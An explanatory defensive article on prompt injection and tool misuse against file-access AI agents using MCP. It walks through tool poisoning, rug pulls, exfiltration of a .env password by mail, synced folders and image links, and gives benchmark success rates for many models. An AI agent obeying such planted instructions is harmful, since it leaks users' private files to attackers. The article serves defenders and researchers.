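# Prompt injection and tool misuse against AI agents with file access, and what a tool-call proxy can catch

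## How an agent reaches files and where a proxy sits

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to carry out a task. The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. An agent with access to a person's disk can do useful work, like sorting a year of invoices, but it also reads whatever the files contain, and text in a file can change what the model does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent can write files as well as read them, a sentence planted in a document can lead it to change files in ways the user didn't ask for.

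Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between AI applications and the programs that offer tools. Its software development kits passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Because the messages have a fixed format and travel over a connection, a defender can put a program on that connection to inspect each message and change, block or log it. This program is called a tool-call proxy, or gateway. It cannot act on anything that doesn't cross the connection, which includes much of what matters to a defender.

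### The example deployment

Take an invented laptop that belongs to Ana. Her home folder looks like this:

```
/home/ana/
├── work/                   the folder the agent may use
│   ├── project/            source code, and a .env file with a database password
│   ├── inbox/              documents downloaded from the web and from mail
│   ├── .vscode/mcp.json    settings: which MCP servers to start, and how
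│   └── notes.md            Ana's running notes
└── work-private/           contracts and tax returns, not for the agent
```

Ana works in a host, the application that runs the model and asks her for approval. The host connects to two MCP servers, programs that offer tools. One is the filesystem server, the reference program that the MCP project publishes for reading, writing and moving files. The other sends mail through a single tool, `send_mail`. The proxy sits between the host and both servers. Ana asks the agent to summarise the inbox into `notes.md`.

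Installing the proxy is less exotic than it sounds. A host normally starts a local server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Ana changes the settings file so that the host starts the proxy, and the proxy starts the real server and relays the messages. (Which also means that anyone who can rewrite `.vscode/mcp.json` can take the proxy out again.)

### One request, from the sentence to the file and back

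Before Ana types anything, the host asks each server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. Each entry in the reply has a name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema for the arguments. The host gives the model these entries along with Ana's prompt, "Summarise the documents in my inbox into notes.md."

The model answers with a choice of tool, here `list_directory` on the inbox folder. It has no connection of its own to the server. In the message flow set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model's choice goes to a client, the component inside the host that handles one server, and the client sends the actual `tools/call` request. The server checks the path, reads the disk and replies. The host adds the reply to the text that the model has in front of it, and the model picks the next call. For one of Ana's documents, that call looks like this:

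```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_text_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/ana/work/inbox/quote-118.txt" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "example-host", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
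    }
  }
}
```

And the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Quote 118: 40 chairs, 2,600 euros, valid until 30 April." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `id` matches the response to its request. The `_meta` block identifies the protocol version and the host's software. If the read fails, the server sets `isError` to true and puts the reason in the text. The specification advises clients to pass such errors to the model so it can correct itself and retry. A proxy that blocks a call must also return a response, and if it returns this kind of error, the model may well try another way to do the same thing.

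With six documents in the inbox, the task takes eight calls, and none of the calls contains Ana's sentence. The agent lists the files once, reads each of the six documents, and then calls `write_file` with the full text of the new `notes.md`.

The user may be able to deny a tool call before it is sent. The specification recommends that a human always have this option and that clients show the call's arguments first. Both are a "should" rather than a "must", so a host that approves every call automatically still conforms. Such decisions belong to the host in any case, because the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes it responsible for connection permissions and security policies.

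### What the filesystem server offers

Version 2026.7.4 of the filesystem server has 14 tools, according to Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026), the page for the Claude extension built on that server. The last two columns below give the server's own labels for each tool, taken from the copy of its README on Vibe Index's *filesystem* page.

| Use | Tools | Read-only hint | Destructive hint |
|---|---|---|---|
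| Reading contents | `read_text_file`, `read_file` (its old name), `read_media_file`, `read_multiple_files` | true | false |
| Listing and looking up | `list_directory`, `list_directory_with_sizes`, `directory_tree`, `search_files`, `get_file_info`, `list_allowed_directories` | true | false |
| Writing | `write_file`, `edit_file` | false | true |
| Writing (new folders) | `create_directory` | false | false |
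| Moving | `move_file` | false | true |

No tool is named delete, but an agent can still erase a document's contents with `write_file`, which overwrites existing files without warning. `move_file` fails if the destination already exists, but a successful move removes the file from its original location. `search_files` matches file names, not contents, so an agent looking for a password has to open candidate files, and each read is a separate request on the connection or a path in a `read_multiple_files` call.

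The README on Vibe Index is newer than version 2026.7.4 and lists two more tools, `append_file` and `copy_file`. A defender should therefore get the tool list from the running server rather than from any document, including this table.

### Allowed directories and hints

An allowed directory is a folder to which the filesystem server is configured to confine its operations. Ana gives it on the command line when the server starts:

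```
mcp-server-filesystem /home/ana/work
```

From then on, the server resolves each path it receives, following symbolic links to the real location, and refuses anything outside `/home/ana/work`. Code enforces this limit at the time of each file operation, though early versions had flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* records one, fixed in 2025, that concerned neighbouring directories such as `work-private`, whose name begins with the allowed directory's name.

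The server treats all files inside the allowed directory the same. The agent needs the inbox for its task but not `project/.env`, and the server allows access to both because both are under `/home/ana/work`. A policy therefore has to treat files like `.env`, or the settings file that starts the proxy, as protected paths, which are off limits even though they are inside the allowed directory.

The newer README describes two options that restrict what the server allows. `--read-only` limits it to the tools that read and list. `--read-only-dir` blocks writes into one folder while leaving the others writable, so Ana could protect her `.vscode` folder from changes and still get her notes. Neither option stops the agent from reading `.env`. An earlier README, in crypto-deploy's *Filesystem MCP Server*, has neither option, so older installations may lack them. The example deployment uses neither.

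The hints in the table are MCP annotations, which a server's developer attaches to a tool to describe how it behaves. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one whose changes may destroy something rather than only add to it. If the developer leaves them out, the protocol treats the tool as not read-only and possibly destructive.

A hint is a true-or-false value in the tool list, and nothing connects it to the code that runs when the call arrives. A developer could mark a tool as read-only and write it to erase the disk. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. According to a post on annotations by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), the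 compromise was to call everything a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

The weight given to hints matters because hosts use them to decide when to ask the user for approval, which the same post describes as their most common use. A host may approve read-only tools silently and stop to ask about destructive ones, so a destructive tool falsely marked read-only would run without the prompt that would have exposed the false hint.

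Accurate hints can also mislead. If a host allows every `read_text_file` call without asking because the tool is read-only, it will also allow a read of `.env`, which puts the password in the context of a model that also has access to a mail tool. Another hint, `openWorldHint`, marks tools that reach outside systems. Every filesystem tool correctly sets it to false, since the server touches only the local disk. But Ana's inbox is full of documents that strangers wrote, and the danger comes from the source of those files, which the hint doesn't describe.

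The server enforces the `readOnlyHint` label only under `--read-only`, when it uses its own label values to decide which tools to register. A call to any unregistered tool then fails as unknown. This works because the same developers wrote the labels, the tools and the enforcement code.

### What changed in July 2026

The current revision of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026). Two changes in the current revision matter most for file access.

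The first concerns Roots, the feature a host used to tell a server which folders it considered relevant. The specification page Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and the protocol never forced a server to stay within them. The filesystem server nevertheless based its access control on them. When an older host supplied roots, they completely replaced the directories set on the command line, and the earlier README recommended roots as the preferred method.

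Suppose Ana starts the server with `/home/ana/work`, but her host advertises `/home/ana` as a root. The server drops her setting and allows access to her whole home folder, including `work-private`. The `--confine-roots` option, described in the newer README, prevents this by allowing only the overlap between the two, which is `/home/ana/work`.

The July revision deprecates Roots, a change the Model Context Protocol project proposed partly because of low adoption. Folders should now be specified in the server's configuration or in the arguments of each call. On a connection that uses the new revision, the filesystem server never requests roots, so the only folders it allows are those given on the command line. Roots will stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so the earliest release that could remove it is the one planned for September 2027.

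The other change removes protocol sessions. Under the previous revision, a connection opened with a handshake, and over HTTP the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to repeat. The new revision drops both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now independent and carries its own version and client details, which is why the sample call above has a long `_meta` block. A proxy therefore needs another way to tell whether a read and a later email belong to the same task.

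The revision does help a proxy in one respect, by requiring that a server's tool list not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests. The list may still change over time and may differ with the caller's authorisation. A proxy can record the list Ana approved and raise an alarm when a description changes.

Requests over HTTP must now also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can permit or refuse `write_file` without reading the message body. This is of limited use for files, because the path is in the body and the tool name is the same whether the agent writes to `notes.md` or to `.vscode/mcp.json`. A local filesystem server that communicates over standard input and output has no such headers.

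The old and new protocol versions will both be in use for some time. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its products when the revision appeared, and the filesystem server accepts both versions, choosing between them based on the first message it receives. A proxy in front of the server therefore has to support both. On an older connection, it should check the host's answer to `roots/list` especially carefully, because that answer can change which directories the server may access, and every path rule depends on those limits.

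### Prompt injection and tool misuse

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. It is called indirect because the attacker never types into the conversation. A document in Ana's inbox might contain, between two ordinary paragraphs, instructions for AI assistants to provide the contents of other files. Ana would see an odd paragraph if she opened the document. The model receives the instructions as text in the same context as her request, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge in their post on annotations.

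Tool misuse is the use of a legitimate tool, within its permissions, to do something the user did not want. Injection is one cause. If the model follows the planted passage, reads `.env` and emails the password to a stranger, both calls are well formed, both tools work as described, and the file is inside the allowed directory.

The model can also cause damage through its own error, without an attacker. Ana asked for a summary "into notes.md". A model that takes this to mean "replace the contents of notes.md with the summary" will call `write_file` and wipe out months of her notes. A scanner for hostile instructions would miss this because there are none. A rule requiring the user's approval before any call overwrites an existing file would catch this call, as well as the same call prompted by an injected instruction.

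How much harm misuse can do depends on which tools an agent has together. The maintainers borrow the software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Ana's deployment has all three, with private data in `.env`, untrusted content in the inbox, and outside communication through `send_mail`. The filesystem server supplies the first two and the mail server the third, so a review of either server alone would miss the combination. Her task doesn't need the mail server, and disconnecting it for the afternoon would protect her more than most filters would.

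### What crosses the proxy

Tool lists pass through the proxy, including each tool's description, schema and hints. Since the model can only choose among the tools that the host shows it, a proxy can remove a tool by deleting its entry from the list. It should also refuse calls to that tool in case one arrives anyway. The Agentic AI Foundation gives GitHub's agentic workflows as a public example, where an allow-list at the gateway limits which tools an agent can see. The proxy should also inspect the descriptions, because the model reads them and a hostile server can plant instructions in them, an attack known as tool poisoning.

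The arguments of every call pass through the proxy. For `write_file`, they include the path and the full text to be written, before anything reaches the disk. The filesystem tools use four argument names for paths (`path`, `paths`, `source` and `destination`), so a rule that checks only `path` would let `move_file` through unexamined. The only arguments to `move_file` and the newer `copy_file` are two paths, so a proxy that searches arguments for passwords can't find those inside the file being moved or copied.

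Tool results pass through the proxy on their way back to the host. This is the last point at which a program outside the host can remove a planted instruction from a document before the model reads it. Text files arrive as plain text, but `read_media_file` returns images and other binary files as encoded data, and finding a sentence in a scanned page requires much more than a text filter.

According to the newer README, the filesystem server also offers files as "resources", which the host can fetch with a `resources/read` request and attach to the model's context without any tool call. The server applies the same directory limits to resources, but a proxy that inspects only `tools/call` would let the whole document through unchecked.

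The most important thing that never reaches the proxy is Ana's intention. The proxy receives a request to write `notes.md`, but the protocol has no field to record that she asked for it, and a planted instruction could produce the same request. The model's reasoning doesn't reach the proxy either, because it happens between the host and the model. If the model has begun to treat a paragraph from `quote-118.txt` as an order, the first sign at the proxy is the resulting call.

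The messages also don't include the state of the disk. A call to `write_file` looks the same whether it creates a new file or overwrites an existing one. A path under `inbox` may be a symbolic link to somewhere else, and a file may have a second name (a hard link) outside the allowed directory, so a permitted write also changes the contents found under that name. A proxy on the same machine can check the disk, but somebody has to build that check, and the disk can change between the check and the call.

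Even the path may need translating. If Ana runs the server in a Docker container, as the README suggests, the calls contain paths such as `/projects/work/notes.md`, which exist only inside the container, so a rule written for `/home/ana/work` will never match.

Even a well-written proxy misses what an agent does through the host's built-in shell or file tools, and this is the largest gap. Many hosts have such tools, especially coding agents. When the agent reads `.env` with a built-in shell command, it sends no MCP message, so the read doesn't appear in the proxy's log. The maintainers point out that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or with the host. Ana can switch off the built-in tools if her host allows it. Otherwise, she needs a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what the whole process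 can read, write or reach, whatever route the request took.

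## Where hostile instructions enter, and how often agents follow them

Defending Ana's agent starts with an inventory of every text the agent reads that somebody other than Ana can write. Each of these texts can carry an indirect prompt injection. For the example deployment, the inventory looks like this:

| Text the agent reads | Who else can write it | What brings it in |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in `inbox/` | Anyone who mails Ana a file or publishes a page she saves | `read_text_file`, `read_multiple_files`, `read_media_file`, `resources/read` |
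| Files in `project/` | Colleagues, and the authors of any packages or repositories Ana copied in | The same |
| `notes.md` | Indirectly, the author of anything the agent has summarised into it | The same |
| File and folder names | Whoever named the attachment or packed the archive | `list_directory`, `directory_tree`, `search_files` |
| Metadata inside documents | The document's author | Arrives with the contents |
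| The result of `send_mail` | The mail server's developer, and possibly the recipient's mail system | The reply to the call |
| Tool names, descriptions and argument schemas | The developer of each server, and anyone who can alter its package | `tools/list` |

The most obvious way for hostile instructions to enter is through the inbox, since any stranger with Ana's address can add a document to it. They can also enter through the `project` folder, because most software projects contain code and text that other people wrote. This route is easier to overlook because Ana thinks of the folder as her own work.

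The model reads file names before anything else on the disk, because the agent lists the inbox before it opens any document. The sender of an attachment usually chooses its name, and Linux file systems typically allow names of up to 255 bytes, which is enough for a full sentence. A rule that stops the agent from opening a suspicious document doesn't stop the model from reading the document's name.

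Metadata can carry hostile instructions because `read_text_file` returns the whole text of a file, including parts that other programs hide. When Ana opens a saved web page in a browser, she sees the rendered page, but the model also gets the comments in its source. In a PDF or a photo, fields such as title and author sit inside the binary data, and whether the model reads them depends on how the host converts the file. `get_file_info` poses almost no risk here because it returns only details such as sizes, dates and permissions.

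`notes.md` belongs on the list because the agent writes it by summarizing the inbox. If a planted sentence survives a summary, it will be in Ana's own notes the next time the agent reads them. Some hosts also load certain files in a project folder as standing instructions, so a sentence planted there carries more weight than it would in a price quote for chairs.

Hostile instructions can enter even through `send_mail`, which only sends, because it returns a result. If the mail server passes on the reason for a failed delivery, the recipient's mail system may have written that reason.

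Ana should also list any content the host adds itself, such as results from a built-in web search, which never passes through the proxy. Some hosts also support sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host to run the model on a prompt the server wrote. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examined three hosts (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) and found that none showed users which prompts came from a server. If neither of Ana's servers needs sampling, the proxy can refuse those requests.

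### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

These entries matter because the model can't reliably treat a document purely as something to summarise. The host joins the tool descriptions, Ana's request and every tool result into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Markers show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and training teaches the model to give those parts different weight, but no code enforces this. Words in a tool result have to be able to influence the output, or the model couldn't summarise them.

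Databases had a similar problem. Programs used to paste a visitor's input into the text of a command, so a cleverly written input could become part of the command. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Current language models have no way to receive instructions and data separately.

Data and instructions are also hard to tell apart in principle, because the same sentence can be either, depending on the task. "Please sign and return the attached form" is information if Ana wants a summary of her letters, but something to act on if she tells the agent to deal with them. An injected sentence can look just as ordinary. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) that injected text is hard to detect because it often becomes malicious only in the context of a particular task.

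Developers train models to resist prompt injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate injections and trained the model to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. Such training lowers the share of attacks that succeed, but some can still get through.

### MCPSEC: predicting entry points from descriptions

Making an inventory by hand becomes tedious as the number of servers grows. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues automated part of the work with MCPSEC, a program that predicts which tools can carry injected text. It uses only each tool's name, description and argument schema, without running the server or reading its code.

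A language model (GPT-5.4 in the main tests) first guesses what lies behind each tool, such as which outside services it contacts and what it stores. The prompt tells the model to include even guesses in which it has little confidence, so as to miss fewer paths. Ordinary code then joins the guesses into paths that lead from an outside source to the agent's context, and checks that each path is well formed. Finally, the model rates each path on four questions and describes how an attack along it might go:

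- Does the outsider's text arrive intact, or does the tool summarise or reduce it?
- Can anyone write to the source, or does that take an account or local access?
- Can the output hold a sentence, or only something like an ID number?
- Does anything filter the text on the way?

Ana can ask the same questions about her own tools by hand. `read_text_file` on the inbox has the worst answer to all four because it returns a stranger's free text, complete and unfiltered. `list_directory` is almost as bad, though the text it returns is shorter. `get_file_info` passes the third question because a file size can't contain a sentence.

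The team tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, which covered web search, browsers, workplace software and cloud platforms. In controlled tests, they confirmed that 95 could carry an outsider's instructions into the agent's context. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. A simpler agent, which used the same model and could revise its own answers, found 81. Twelve of its 14 misses were in collaboration tools such as GitHub's. It tended to treat operations like merging a pull request as trusted, so it overlooked titles, profile biographies and other short fields that, like file names, can contain text written by other users.

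The 94 out of 95 result is less impressive because MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and flagging every tool would have found all 95. Nobody knows how many of the other 49 flags were wrong, because some of the unconfirmed tools may be safe and others were unsuitable for testing. After reading the source code, the evaluators judged 35 of the 143 predicted attacks implausible, often because the tool's normal operation discarded the outsider's text and returned only an ID or a count. For a defender, the more useful finding is that 132 of the 143 flagged tools did nothing to filter outside text before returning it.

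The sample included no filesystem server, and descriptions are less informative for file-reading tools because the danger depends on who wrote the files they read. MCPSEC would be more useful to Ana when she is deciding whether to connect a third server, but it assumes that the server is honest and its descriptions are true, so it isn't designed to detect malicious descriptions.

### Tool poisoning, step by step

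Tool poisoning isn't limited to descriptions, since the model also reads each tool's name and argument schema. The attacker needs to get a hostile server, or a hostile version of a good one, connected to the victim's host. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (a different Zhang from the one behind MCPSEC), built a case in which a poisoned description makes an agent misuse the same filesystem server that Ana runs:

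1. The host connects to a server that looks up medical papers and asks for its tool list.
2. The server returns a tool for fetching an article's details. Its description covers that job and then adds an instruction that concerns a file on the user's machine.
3. The host places this description in the model's context, next to the descriptions of the filesystem tools.
4. The user asks about an article.
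5. The agent follows the planted instruction and calls `read_text_file` on a file of personal information.
6. It then writes the phone number from that file to a path the attacker chose.

Both harmful calls go to the legitimate server, which executes them like any other call. The poisoned tool doesn't have to run, because the model reads its description as soon as the tool appears in the tool list. A proxy has two good chances to intervene. It can inspect the tool list, where the planted instruction appears in plain text, and it can block the agent from reading the personal file, whatever prompted the request.

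The host will request the tool list again after Ana installs the server, so reviewing the description at installation isn't enough. A server can return a harmless description on the day she approves it and a poisoned one a week later, which is often called a rug pull. The original developer may not be involved if somebody else has taken over the package. Common installation habits make this easier. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity, so restarting the server could fetch different code and a different description. A proxy that recorded the approved list can detect the change, a technique known as pinning.

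A tool description can also give directions for another server's tools, as the medical one does, and it stays in the context for every task while its server is connected. A planted line about how to address outgoing mail could therefore change how the agent uses `send_mail` in a task unrelated to medicine. Even a careful review of the mail server would not reveal the instruction, because it is in a different server's tool list.

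Tool names and schemas can also mislead the model. In MCP Security Bench, some hostile tools had a genuine tool's name plus a small suffix, and others had descriptions presenting them as the best choice. A third group had an extra argument for information the tool didn't need, and the agents usually filled it in.

### What the 2025 benchmarks measured

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and earlier on 2,000 attack cases, using real tools on real MCP servers. Most attacks were meant to cause a concrete effect in the agent's workspace, such as an altered file, and the benchmark checked whether that effect had occurred. The average attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker reached the goal, was 40.35% across twelve types of attack.

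That average mixes serious and trivial attacks. The type with the highest rate, at 76.5%, was the extra argument, and in the published example the information it extracts is the name of the language model. Few users would mind losing that. The individual results are more useful:

| Model | Poisoned description | Tool result posing as the user | Instruction in a retrieved file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 30% |
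| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0% |
| Average of all ten models | 20.2% | 45.7% | 20% |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a tool result made to look like a user message, but it followed those in a poisoned tool description about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar gap, and GPT-4o mini shows the reverse. GPT-5's gap is possibly because OpenAI trained it not to trust tool results, while tool descriptions reached it as part of the system prompt, which models learn to follow. Whatever the reason, a model that resists hostile instructions in tool results may still follow them in tool descriptions, so a proxy should inspect both.

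The last column is the closest match to Ana's inbox but also the least reliable. Its values are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model was tested on about 20 cases.

The benchmark also found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because carrying out the attacker's task takes the same tool-use skills as carrying out the user's. GPT-5 was a partial exception. It completed the second-highest share of user tasks, but attacks on it succeeded less often than average. Results for 2026 models suggest that training can outweigh the effect of capability.

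### Does MCP itself make attacks easier?

Maloyan and Namiot claim that MCP's design raises attack success by 23 to 41% compared with connecting the same tools without MCP. They ran 847 attack scenarios with five MCP servers, including a filesystem server, and three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They then repeated the attacks with direct function calls instead of MCP.

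| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server steering another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The differences are in percentage points, so "by 23 to 41%" is misleading. The overall rate doubled. The range also leaves out the top row, which is most like a hostile document in Ana's inbox and shows the smallest increase. When the two researchers compare their results with earlier benchmarks, they report an increase of only 7 to 15 points.

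It's also unclear why MCP should have such a large effect on the first two attacks, since a direct function call puts the same hostile text into the same context. The third row is easier to explain, because MCP makes it easy to connect servers from unrelated developers and doesn't isolate them from one another. Attacks from one hostile server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% when it was one of five. These results give Ana another reason to disconnect the mail server when she doesn't need it, but they don't establish how much risk MCP adds with a 2026 model.

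### How well 2026 models resist

The most useful recent figures come from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm that collects attacks through public competitions. The test comes from outside the AI developers, but they are involved in the work behind it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes co-wrote a paper describing one of the competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

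The version of the test that OpenAI reports has 1,810 attacks collected in the first months of 2026. They cover coding, computer use and tool use, and the attackers' goals include stealing and destroying data. The score is the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Anthropic's figures below are those quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

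| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
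| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% | OpenAI, September 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, at 20.0% and at 27.0%, so the two tests differed in some way, possibly in the set of attacks, the settings or the version of the model. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%. Each developer's own figures do show a large improvement over its previous model.

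Attack success rates are lower in OpenAI's internal tests. On indirect injections generated with GPT-Red, the rate fell from 3.77% per query for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI used the same automated attacker in training, so these attacks probably resemble what the model has learned to resist. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures for the other two GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, both slightly better than Sol. On Gray Swan's test, both did worse than Sol.

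Results also depend on what the agent is doing and on the protections around the model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered that 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The safeguards helped Opus 4.8 far more in a browser, cutting the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to a later VentureBeat article. If Ana's host runs a model without its developer's safeguards, she can't rely on a figure measured with them.

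*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, covers Anthropic's report of no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. The article also mentions OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

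Another of OpenAI's tests more closely resembles an agent reading a file on Ana's disk. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task without an internet connection and left a simulated message board in the local browser cache. The board contained instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. But GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only 3.77% of the time on OpenAI's standard injection tests, which suggests that a model can do much worse in situations those tests don't cover.

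OpenAI says the Gray Swan test plants instructions in untrusted content. GPT-5's 2025 results are a good reason not to assume that the low rates also hold for poisoned tool descriptions.

### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can send Ana more than one document. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

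| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 86% |

Real attempts are not independent, and measured rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. For Opus 5 it predicts about 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured figure is 2.0%. Rates probably grow more slowly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If a model always resists in a particular situation, more attempts there don't raise the failure rate.

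So the formula probably overstates the danger to Ana from one persistent sender. But an attacker can send the same document to many people. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. Ana can't tell in advance whether her agent will be among them. If the proxy has a rule against reading `.env`, it will refuse a `read_text_file` call for that file even when the model follows the hostile instructions.

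## Attacks that make the agent read and disclose files

Even after a model follows a planted instruction, a stranger learns Ana's database password only if the agent reads the file that contains it and the contents then leave the laptop. Stopping either step prevents the disclosure, but different programs often handle the two steps, so a control on one step may have no access to the other.

A rule about which paths the agent may read can help a great deal when an attack makes it open a file Ana never wanted it to open, but hardly at all when she asked for the read herself and only the sending is part of the attack.

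### Three calls from an inbox document to a stranger

Ana asks for her usual summary of the inbox. One document, `delivery-terms.txt`, contains a planted passage about the project's settings, and the model follows it. Among the calls for the summary are these three:

```
1  filesystem server  read_text_file  path: /home/ana/work/inbox/delivery-terms.txt
2  filesystem server  read_text_file  path: /home/ana/work/project/.env
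3  mail server        send_mail       to: an outside address, body: includes the password
```

All three calls are valid, and what a proxy sees of them depends on where Ana installed it:

| Call | Proxy on the filesystem server only | Proxy on both servers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox document | The path, then the full text with the planted passage | The same |
| Read `.env` | The path, then the password in the result | The same |
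| Send the mail | Nothing | The recipient and the message, including the password |

The read of `.env` is the easiest call to stop, using a rule that protects the file's path. The rule has to cover `move_file` as well as the reading tools, because otherwise the agent could move the file to an unprotected path and read the password there.

Without that rule, a proxy on the filesystem server alone logs two successful reads and nothing else. Somebody investigating later couldn't tell from this log whether the password had left the laptop. (If the model runs in the cloud, the password has at least reached the company that runs it, because the host includes tool results in what it sends to the model.)

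A proxy on both servers can also check the mail before it is sent. It can refuse an unfamiliar recipient or search the message for passwords. If it keeps a record of earlier calls, it can apply rules that link a file read to a later send.

### Ways out that don't need a mail server

Ana could disconnect the mail server, which would make the third call impossible. The contents of a file can still leave in other ways.

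One is a write into a shared or synchronised folder. Suppose Ana shares `project/` with colleagues through a file-syncing program. The agent writes the password into a text file there, and a few minutes later the program syncs it to everyone with access, possibly including an outside contractor. The filesystem server has only made a local write that its settings allow. A proxy in front of the server can inspect the text in a `write_file` call, but a `move_file` call contains only two paths. The proxy also can't tell from a path that a folder is shared, so Ana has to put that in the policy.

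The agent's answer can also leak data. Some hosts load images from the web when they display an answer. If the model includes an image link with stolen data in its address, the host's request for the image sends the data to the owner of that website. The answer goes from the model to the host to Ana's screen without passing through the proxy, so the host has to prevent this leak by not loading remote images. The same kind of link in `notes.md` would leak data when Ana opened the file in a program that loads remote images, but the proxy could catch that link because it would be in the text of the `write_file` call.

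A message to the user can leak data in the same way. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from the security firm PromptArmor, describes such an attack on Microsoft's agent for its office software. Willison (2026) drew attention to it on 26 May. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asks permission before it sends mail or posts a Teams message, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. A planted instruction made it send the user a message with images whose addresses contained download links for the user's files. The links leaked when the user opened the message, and anyone with a link could download the file. If Ana's policy exempts mail to her own address from approval, it has the same gap.

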